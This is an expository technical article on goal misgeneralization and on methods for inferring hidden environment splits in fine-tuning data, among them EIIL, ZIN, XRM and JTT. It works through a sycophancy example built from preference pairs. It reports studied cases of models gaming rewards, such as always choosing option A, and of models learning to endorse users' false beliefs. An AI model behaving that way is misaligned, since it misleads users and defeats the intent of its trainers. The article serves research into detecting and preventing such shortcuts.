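# Finding hidden environment splits in fine-tuning data to prevent goal misgeneralization

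## How one fine-tuning dataset can fit two different goals

Fine-tuning is a second round of training for a language model. The first round, on huge amounts of text, produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning, on a far smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The people who make that dataset want the model to learn a particular rule, such as "give the accurate answer". But the model is trained only on examples, and a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule.

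If the accurate answers in a dataset mostly happen to agree with what the user already believes, a model that follows the rule "agree with the user" gets almost the same training score as one that follows "be accurate". A feature or rule that predicts the training labels well but isn't what the model is meant to learn is called a shortcut, or a "spurious feature" in much of the literature. The two rules give different answers only when the user is wrong, and a model that has learned the shortcut will then fluently support the user's error.

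Research on distribution shift studies how models perform on data unlike their training data. Some of its methods search the training set for the subset where the shortcut fails, without labels that mark it, so that training can give that subset more influence.

### Goal misgeneralization

The safety literature calls this failure goal misgeneralization. A model stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the right behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always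 at the far right, against the end wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The reward in that experiment was correct because it rewarded only getting the coin. If the designers had rewarded reaching the end wall instead, running right would have scored well, and the designers would have been at fault. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the agent scores. Unwanted behaviour scores highly under a wrong reward, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it. The agent also kept its ability to dodge and jump, whereas an agent whose capability had failed would have died or got stuck.

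*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish incompetence from wrong goals. It considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent also gets better at achieving the wrong goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In one case, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluates it. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so the samples fit both "ask for what you need, then compute" and "ask at least one question, then compute". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when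 given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied. The samples were in the prompt and Gopher was not trained on them, so this example shows the same ambiguity without fine-tuning.

Their fine-tuned example was less certain. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned a goal of being informative, which training on innocent questions never separated from the intended goal. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was wrong instead. Shah and colleagues left the question open, and settling it would require knowing how the labellers would have rated a refusal.

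In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions, all with the correct option at A. They rewarded language models for correct choices, then tested them with the positions shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B dropped from 0.82 to 0.31, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models from the Qwen2.5 family kept high accuracy after the same training. Solving the problem and always choosing A both fitted the training data perfectly, so which rule a model learned depended on something about the model.

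### Demonstrations, preference pairs and two losses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current post-training into three main parts: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The maths experiment is an example of reinforcement learning on such tasks. Most of the methods for finding hidden splits would apply to supervised and preference fine-tuning data.

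In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, known as demonstrations, and train the model to assign those responses a higher probability. This teaches the model format and basic instruction-following. It also teaches whatever else the demonstrations have in common, because learning any regularity that helps predict the next word lowers the loss.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. Typically the model writes both responses and a person chooses between them. This approach is appealing largely because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. However, the preferred response may be more accurate, longer, politer and closer to the user's views all at once, and the pair doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice.

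A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give any response a score. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

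where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred response far higher, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises above the preferred one's. A second training stage then optimises the language model for high reward scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

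Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best policy π under that penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability π₀(y | x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves a loss written entirely in terms of the language model:

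−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

Each training step makes y⁺ more probable and y⁻ less probable, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. A DPO-trained model can therefore learn a shortcut that a reward model would pick up, but there is no separate reward model to inspect. DPO papers call π₀ the reference model, a term that has a different meaning in the search for hidden splits.

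### A thousand preference pairs

A fine-tuning dataset might contain 1,000 preference pairs. In each, the user states an opinion, and the label favours an accurate response over an inaccurate one. In 950 pairs, the accurate response agrees with the user and the inaccurate one disagrees. In the other 50, the user is mistaken, so the accurate response disagrees and the inaccurate one agrees. Those 50 are conflict examples, which are training examples where the shortcut (prefer agreement) and the intended rule (prefer accuracy) give different answers.

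| Rule | 950 agreeing pairs | 50 conflict pairs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the accurate response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefer the response that agrees | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Prefer the accurate response, but misjudge one pair in twenty at random | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last two rows describe different models, one that judges accuracy fairly well with occasional mistakes and one that flatters the user. Because their averages are the same, a test set drawn in the same proportions would not distinguish them.

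Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, and a reward model that only rewards agreement with the user can make that average low. Suppose it gives a score of a to responses that agree with the user and 0 to those that do not. The Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the 1,000 pairs, is then 0.95 log(1 + e^(−a)) + 0.05 log(1 + e^a). Its minimum is 0.20, at a = log 19, or about 2.9. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the model can remove 71% of the loss by rewarding agreement, without learning anything about accuracy. A model that judged accuracy perfectly could bring the loss down to zero, so the data do favour the intended rule, but only by the remaining 0.20. Accuracy is also harder to learn, because judging it takes knowledge of the subject, while the user's opinion is stated in the prompt. Langosco and colleagues expect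 models to learn proxies like this, which are simpler than the real objective.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. Because training never reaches the exact optimum, the theorem covers all policies that fall short of it by no more than some tolerance. If the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal differ is no larger than that tolerance, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy. For the 1,000 pairs, the tolerance is 0.05, which is how far "prefer agreement" falls short of perfect accuracy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which rule a model learns depends on the model and the training method.

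There is also no safe proportion of conflict examples. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. But in a maze game from the same paper, the agent kept relying on location until the target's position varied quite widely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset with the same 95-to-5 split as the 1,000 pairs. The dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

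Here, a group is a subset defined by a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for "prefer agreement". Environments are coarser subsets. The relation between shortcut and label is fixed within each environment but varies between them. Waterbirds divides naturally into two environments, birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one, and each contains two groups. In the preference example, if the preferred response is always listed first, the 950 and the 50 examples are both groups and environments.

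Real preference data are messier. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it, which is what "prefer agreement" amounts to on the 50 pairs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which of 23 response features predicted human choices in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a much weaker effect in three datasets. Preferred responses were only slightly more validating, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But the paper points out that a dataset full of valid claims can still teach a broad link between agreement and reward, even if it rewards agreement for the right reason. The 950 pairs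 are an exaggerated version of such a dataset.

The example may be too neat. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned sycophantic agreement through DPO from pairs in which 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. The signal was spread thinly over the data. Sorting such pairs by visible agreement would not isolate the cause, and there may be no small set of 50 pairs to find. More data of the same kind may not help either, because preference training can leave a model relying on a shortcut however many pairs it trains on.

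### How far a classifier's shortcut is a goal

Most methods for finding hidden splits were developed on classifiers, such as those trained on Waterbirds, and a bird classifier does not obviously have goals. But Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that a model's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent one internally, and they interpret several known classifier failures this way. On their interpretation, a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler had the goal of detecting rulers. Whether or not classifiers have goals, the problem has the same structure: two rules fit the training data but give different answers on other data. The most direct remedy is also the same, to train on examples where the rules differ.

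The likeness between agents and classifiers is weaker when it comes to capability. A CoinRun agent that jumps every obstacle but runs past the coin clearly has skills and is using them for the wrong goal. A classifier that labels every bird over water a waterbird may have learned to recognise birds without using that knowledge, or it may never have learned. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these two cases are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. They are easier to tell apart in language models that write out their reasoning. Mishra and colleagues counted the cases in which a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 66% when another language model judged the reasoning and 19% when a mechanical check looked for the right number. In a good share of its errors, then, this model could still work out the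 correct answer but did not choose it. The gap between the two measures leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but both fell after training with shuffled positions, to 6% and zero respectively.

Goal misgeneralization and ordinary shortcut learning also differ in their consequences. A classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels individual images, while an agent can spend a whole episode skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. One of Shah and colleagues' agents, which had learned to follow a partner, scored far worse than random play when the partner led it astray. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' account, the shortcut replaces a reward function in goal misgeneralization and a policy in ordinary shortcut learning.

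A reward model is a classifier of pairs, so evidence from image and text classifiers applies to it fairly directly, but its scores then become the objective for another model. If the reward model has learned "prefer agreement", the language model trained against it receives a reward that is wrong in the strict sense, and the more competently it optimises that reward, the more it will flatter. Neglecting the same 50 pairs therefore gives the reward model a shortcut, which then becomes the language model's goal.

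### The hope of finding the fifty

A developer who had a list of the 50 conflict pairs could give them more weight, or read them to see what they share. Environment inference tries to produce such a list algorithmically, by assigning training examples to environments without using environment labels. It usually starts with a reference model, a first model whose errors or features are used to split the data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a reference model's reliance on the shortcut to find the split. If ordinary training produces such a model, the examples on which the shortcut fails should stand out. In the preference example, the best agreement-only reward model has a loss of about 3 on each of the 50 conflict pairs and about 0.05 on each of the other 950.

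Creager and colleagues search for the split of the data into two environments that makes the relation between the reference model's features and the labels differ most between them. They prove that if the reference model relies on the shortcut alone, this split puts the examples where shortcut and label agree in one environment and those where they disagree in the other. Applied to the 1,000 pairs, it would separate the 950 from the 50 without any information about opinions or agreement. On Waterbirds, their method recovered roughly this split, with one environment containing mostly birds on mismatched backgrounds.

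The proof assumes a reference model that follows only the shortcut, so it doesn't cover a model that mixes the shortcut with the intended rule. A model that has memorised its training set makes no errors there to sort the examples by. This happened with Sagawa and colleagues' network, which classified all its training images correctly. The labels on the 50 conflict examples must also be right, because 50 labelling mistakes would produce the same high losses. More fundamentally, no algorithm can tell from the data alone which of two rules is the shortcut without some further assumption. And where the two rules never disagree, as in the maths questions whose answer was always A, there are no conflict examples to find.

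## When a hidden split can be found from the data alone

A developer who suspects a shortcut should first ask whether it could be detected from the dataset. The answer depends on how the shortcut and the intended rule relate across the examples, and there are three cases.

The data may contain rare examples in which the intended and unintended goals conflict, like the 50 pairs in which the user is mistaken. These examples separate "prefer accuracy" from "prefer agreement", and the task is to find them.

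The shortcut may also be more reliable in some parts of the data than in others. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from two websites, 500 from each, and users were mistaken in 5 of the pairs from one site and 45 from the other. Agreement then predicts the label 99% of the time on one site and 91% on the other, while accuracy predicts it every time on both. A developer who recorded the site can see that agreement is the less stable predictor without identifying any conflict examples.

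Finally, the two rules may never disagree, as in the maths questions whose correct option was always A. However a developer splits those questions, both rules score the same in every part, and giving one part more weight changes both scores equally. Noisy labels would not help, since a wrong label counts against both rules. The reinforcement learning method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same limit. It assumes that the agent can train on levels where the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour, and that the reward there is reliable. If no such levels exist before deployment, a different assumption is needed. In fine-tuning, the developer has to add examples on which the rules disagree.

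In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear model with Gaussian noise in which the learner knows which environment each example came from. If the shortcut relates to the label in the same way in every environment, the learner cannot identify the intended features from any amount of data. If the relation differs by an amount γ, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving the difference quadruples the data required. Their basic guarantee also requires at least one more environment than there are independent shortcut features, so ruling out length, politeness and agreement at once would take four environments. Fewer can be enough when the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

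Their experiments support the theory less firmly. When they raised γ from 0 to 0.8 on a dataset of coloured digits, the worst-group accuracy of a method that uses the environments rose from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training, which ignores the environments, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so a weaker shortcut probably explains much of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also show that fast algorithms can fail even when the data identify the intended features, assuming a related search problem is hard. On synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

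### Two processes that produce the same data

Finding the conflict examples is not enough to identify which rule is the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small example. It has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, a yes-or-no label, and two environments of equal size whose data the learner receives as a single pool.

In one version, X₁ is the intended feature, and the label matches it with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.85. In the other version, X₂ is the intended feature, and the label matches it with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.75. The pooled shares are as follows.

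| Features that match the label | X₁ intended | X₂ intended | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| X₁ only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| X₂ only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Half the labels are "yes" in both versions, so the pooled data are identical. An algorithm given only the pooled data will treat the two versions alike and be wrong about at least one. If the environments were marked, the intended feature would be easy to identify, because it is the one whose reliability stays constant across them.

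X₁ and X₂ conflict in 32.5% of the data, and the label matches X₂ in about two-thirds of those cases. If X₁ stands for accuracy and X₂ for agreement with the user, a developer could count every conflict pair and still not know which one has the stable relation to the label. The 1,000 pairs were easier because their labels contained no mistakes, so only "prefer accuracy" fitted them all. When labels are noisy, neither rule fits perfectly, and the data may no longer single out one of them.

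Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label stays the same across environments. For any dataset pooled from several environments in which the shortcut features are related to the label, another process would generate exactly the same data but have different invariant features, including some of the original shortcuts. The proof constructs this process by changing the order of generation. The original process draws the intended features, then the label, then the shortcut. The new one draws the shortcut, then the label given the shortcut, then the intended features given both. With the right conditional probabilities, both processes produce the same joint distribution.

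Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a matching result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In their example, the intended part of the graph mismatches the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part mismatches it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both parts mismatch the label 20% of the time, so they can't be told apart. Chen and colleagues state two assumptions and prove that learning can fail if either one doesn't hold. "Variation sufficiency" requires every spurious part's relation to the label to change between at least two environments, while the intended part's relation stays the same. "Variation consistency" requires the intended part to be either the stronger predictor in every environment or the weaker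 one in every environment.

Chen and colleagues also write that variation consistency resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it isn't enough by itself. When X₁ is the intended feature, its 75% is below the shortcut's 80% and 90%. When X₂ is intended, its 85% is above the shortcut's 80% and 70%. Both versions therefore satisfy both assumptions and still produce the same data, so the learner would need another fact to tell them apart, such as whether the intended feature is the stronger one. Chen and colleagues' method does well on synthetic graphs in both situations. With the intended part at 0.8 and the spurious part at 0.9, it scored 76.4%, against 51.4% for ordinary training. With the spurious part at 0.7, the scores were 83.7% and 75.7%. But these results don't test the counterexample, because none of the four synthetic datasets is a copy of another with the roles of the two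 parts exchanged.

### Reversing shape and colour

Lin and colleagues ran that test on images. ColoredMNIST, a standard benchmark, shows handwritten digits in red or green. Its label follows the digit's shape with 25% noise, and colour is a shortcut that matches the label more often than shape does. They built a second version with the probabilities of the counterexample, in which the label follows colour and shape is the shortcut. In the test images of both versions, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

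| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the intended feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL, a method from Creager and colleagues, infers the environments from a reference model. Learning from Failure trains a second model mainly on the examples a biased first model gets wrong. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every known environment.

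When shape was the intended feature, EIIL matched IRM without environment labels. On the reversed dataset, it did far worse than guessing. EIIL seems to have learned shape on both datasets, since its training accuracy was 72.5% on one and 74.0% on the other, close to the 75% that shape alone would give. Only IRM did well on both, because it was given the environment labels, which distinguish the two datasets.

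*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to four datasets. XRM infers environments from the mistakes that two networks make on examples held out from their training. The researchers then trained a classifier to do well on the worst group. They varied which feature was intended and whether it was the stronger or weaker predictor in training.

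| Intended feature | Match with the label in training (intended / shortcut) | Ordinary training | XRM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% / 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% / 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 75% / 85% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% / 75% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM did better than ordinary training on both datasets where shape was the intended feature, and worse on both where colour was. Ordinary training reached the best possible score whenever colour was intended, even when colour was the weaker predictor. But when shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, the pooled training data are the same whichever feature is intended, and the same is true when the percentages are swapped. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that a developer therefore cannot tell from the training data alone whether to use XRM or ordinary training.

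### When the intended rule is learned first

These methods work on the usual benchmarks because they assume that the model learns the shortcut before the intended rule. Networks learn colour more easily than shape, so a first model relies on colour. Its errors mark the images where colour predicts the wrong label, and the second round of training moves the model away from colour. If colour was the intended feature, the same steps train the final model away from the feature it should use.

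Whether the split can be found also depends on which feature predicts the label better. Lin and colleagues simulated two numerical features that were equally easy to learn, with a shortcut whose reliability changed over time. When the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut about 85% on average, EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, against 57.3% for ordinary training. When they lowered the intended feature's match rate to 80%, making the shortcut the stronger predictor, EIIL scored 49.2% and ordinary training 25.8%. EIIL beat ordinary training by a wide margin in all four settings where the shortcut was clearly stronger, and by about five points in one where the two features were equally predictive. So a reference model can follow the intended rule because that rule predicts better, and a split based on the model's behaviour then leads training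 to favour the shortcut.

In fine-tuning, the intended rule is sometimes easier to learn than the alternatives. For example, demonstrations may be meant to teach a model to reply in the user's language. That language is obvious from the first few words of the prompt, while a competing regularity, such as a link between certain topics and replies in French, takes more data to learn. A method that discards whatever the model learns first would discard the intended rule here.

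Pretraining complicates this further. Judging accuracy is hard for a network trained from scratch, but a large language model already knows a great deal, and fine-tuning may only have to draw on that knowledge. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, some of the larger Qwen models kept solving the maths problems even though "choose A" would have earned the same reward. The preference pairs such a model gets wrong may be mostly ones that annotators mislabelled. If so, giving those pairs extra weight would teach it the annotators' mistakes.

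No general theory yet predicts which rule a given model will learn first. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that how to describe such tendencies is an open problem, and that choosing a training method or architecture to suit a dataset is still largely trial and error. The rule a model learns also depends on its training data. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) summarises a result by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer trained on low-diversity data learned a shortcut based on position. With more diverse data, it learned to retrieve by content, which also works on unfamiliar inputs, and the change from one to the other was abrupt.

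A developer can at least test the assumption on their own model. A few dozen handwritten conflict examples are enough to show whether an early version of the model tends to follow the suspected shortcut or the intended rule. But the developer must already suspect a particular shortcut, and environment inference was appealing because it might find shortcuts nobody had thought of.

### How side information separates the two rules

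Instead of assuming something about the model, a developer can use more of what is known about the data. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, takes side information Z that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It solves

min over φ, w and max over ρ, w₁, …, w_K of R(w, φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, φ)].

φ extracts features from the input, w is a classifier shared by all the data, and R is their average loss. The function ρ uses only Z to assign each example, possibly in fractions, to K environments. Rₖ is the part of the loss that comes from environment k, and wₖ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The term in brackets measures how much wₖ improves on the shared classifier. If the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, there is no improvement. If one of the features is a shortcut, some split allows an improvement, and ρ is chosen to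 make it as large as possible. The minimisation then pushes φ away from features that allow such improvements.

In the coloured-digits example, suppose that shape is the intended feature and Z records the true environment. A classifier that uses shape alone has no penalty. One that uses both shape and colour has an ordinary loss that is 0.21 lower, and its penalty is only 0.0085. The penalty is small because colour's reliability differs only from 80% to 90% between environments, so specialists improve little on the shared classifier. Shape alone therefore has the lower total loss only when the penalty's weight λ is above about 24.

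Whether ZIN finds the intended features depends on two conditions on Z:

- **Preserving condition:** once the intended features are known, no grouping based on Z adds information about the label. In symbols, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ, where X_v stands for the intended features and H for the uncertainty that remains about the label Y.
- **Distinguishing condition:** for every shortcut feature, some grouping based on Z does add information, so that H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least some constant above zero, where X_s is that shortcut.

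Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient, given a flexible enough classifier, a suitable λ and some regularity assumptions, and that each is necessary for their method. ZIN discards an intended feature if the preserving condition fails, and keeps a shortcut if the distinguishing condition fails. The guarantee covers selecting among given features and, under further conditions, linear combinations of them, so it does not extend to a deep network that learns its own features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions for environments known in advance, and adds that shortcuts must not exactly compensate for an intended feature the model has left out.

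A simulation shows the effect of each failure. Every example had two map coordinates, and the shortcut's reliability varied with only one of them. The intended feature matched the label 80% of the time, so a model using only that feature could be at most 80% accurate.

| Side information | Preserving condition | Distinguishing condition | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Holds | Holds | 77.3% |
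| The coordinate that matters | Holds | Holds | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | Holds | Fails | 16.8% |
| The inputs themselves | Fails | Holds | 26.0% |
| Inputs and labels | Fails | Holds | 58.9% |

Using inputs and labels as side information means inferring the environments from the training set itself. Lin and colleagues prove that this always violates the preserving condition. If the split can depend on each example's label, it can separate the examples that fit the intended rule from those that don't, which makes even the intended rule look unstable across environments. They say EIIL violates the condition too, because it assigns each example to an environment separately. Creager and colleagues' proof avoids this problem only by assuming a reference model that follows the shortcut.

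On real data, ZIN's benefit depended on how much relevant side information it was given. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, using a sample in which gender predicted smiling. They never gave ZIN the gender labels. With one other attribute as side information, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. With seven attributes, including hair colour and glasses, it rose to 67.3%. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

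Using side information (Z) can give worse results than using none. In one test, models classified land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other regions. They scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate containing information about land cover, which breaks the preserving condition. EIIL, which uses no side information, scored 64.8%, so a method that relies on an assumption instead can do better than one with an imperfect Z if the assumption happens to hold.

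### Side information in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets often include information that could serve as Z, such as each pair's labeller, source, date and prompt type, and the model that wrote the responses. For preference pairs, the preserving condition requires that accuracy predict the choice equally well for every value of Z, and the distinguishing condition requires that agreement's influence on the choice vary with Z. None of the experiments above used such data, so the assessments below are inferences from these conditions.

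| Record | What would break the preserving condition | What would meet the distinguishing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Some annotators are more careful or expert than others | Annotators differ in how often they share the user's view |
| Source | Sites or vendors use different guidelines, or differ in label quality | Users on some sites state mistaken opinions more often |
| Date | The guidelines change partway through | The responses become more flattering over time |
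| Prompt type | Accuracy is harder to judge on specialist topics | Opinions come up more in politics than in coding |
| Generating model | One model's responses are better in ways that accuracy doesn't capture | Models differ in how readily they agree |

Annotator identity can reflect differences in skill as well as taste, so using it to find the split can lead ZIN to discard the wrong feature. Suppose one annotator picks the accurate response 95% of the time and another 70%, while both pick the agreeable response 85% of the time. ZIN would treat accuracy as unstable and keep agreeableness. A developer could reduce this risk by using only annotators who do about equally well on test questions with known answers.

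Source and prompt type have the same weakness. A source with many mistaken users may well be one where the facts are obscure, in which case accuracy becomes less reliable along with agreement. Prompt type is safest when the topics are about equally hard to judge and differ mainly in how often users state opinions.

Splitting the data by date helps if the developers switched to a more flattering model partway through while the annotators carried on as before. Date looks like the cleanest choice if the guidelines and the workforce stayed the same, but the split may be useless if nothing else changed either.

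Information about the generating model needs more careful handling. If the record shows which model wrote each response, it may predict the choice directly, as climate predicted land cover, because one model is better. Recording only which two models produced the pair removes that direct clue but still leaves any differences in how reliably people can judge those models' answers.

A simple statistical test exists for choosing Z, but it does little for preference pairs. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variable independent of the label meets the preserving condition, provided that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure and not a coincidental cancellation. Independence from the label is much easier to check than the condition itself, which refers to intended features that nobody has identified yet. In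 preference data, though, developers commonly shuffle the two responses, so the label records only whether the first or the second one won. Anything recorded about the pair as a whole is then automatically independent of the label, through the kind of cancellation that the proof rules out. For example, a split between the careful and the careless annotator would pass the test because each picks the first response half the time, even though their labels follow accuracy to different degrees.

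Even ideal side information exposes only shortcuts whose influence on the label varies. Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, which in preference data is a person's choice. If annotators everywhere favour agreeable responses to the same extent, agreeableness is a stable cause of their choices, and by that definition ZIN should keep it. The developers may still regard it as a shortcut, but that judgement comes from what they want the model to do and isn't recorded in the data.

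## Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Developers who assume that a model learns the shortcut before the intended rule can look for conflict examples among the model's mistakes. They train a reference model until it picks up the shortcut, then list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new model with more weight on those examples.

Versions of this approach differ mainly in how they stop the reference model from learning too much and in whether they list its mistakes once or keep revising the list.

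### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe one of the simplest versions, usually shortened to JTT:

1. Train a reference model f in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the error set, E = {(x, y) : f(x) ≠ y}, which contains every training example that f misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
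4. Train a final model on the new set in the ordinary way.

Training the final model therefore minimises λ Σ ℓ(x, y) over the examples in E plus Σ ℓ(x, y) over the rest, where ℓ is the usual loss.

For preference pairs, a mistake means scoring the rejected response above the preferred one. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that rewards only agreement makes mistakes on exactly the 50 conflict pairs. Weighting those pairs by λ = 20 makes them count as 1,000 and the whole set as 1,950. "Prefer agreement" is then right on 950 of the 1,950, or about 49%, which is no better than guessing, while "prefer accuracy" is still right on all of them.

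A much larger factor would reverse the shortcut. With λ = 100, "prefer disagreement" is right on 84% of the weighted data and is as easy to learn as "prefer agreement" was, so the final model might learn to contradict users.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used T = 60 and λ = 100. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% for ordinary training, compared with 72.6% here, so gains from different papers are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings using a validation set with group labels, and JTT's worst-group accuracy drops sharply without one.

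They also used the group labels to check what the error set contained. It had about 260 images. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Group | Training images | Frequency in the error set relative to the training set | Approximate share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.9 times | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 7.0 times | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.4 times | 53% |
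| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 times | 1% |

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, which makes a model less likely to predict that label whatever the background.

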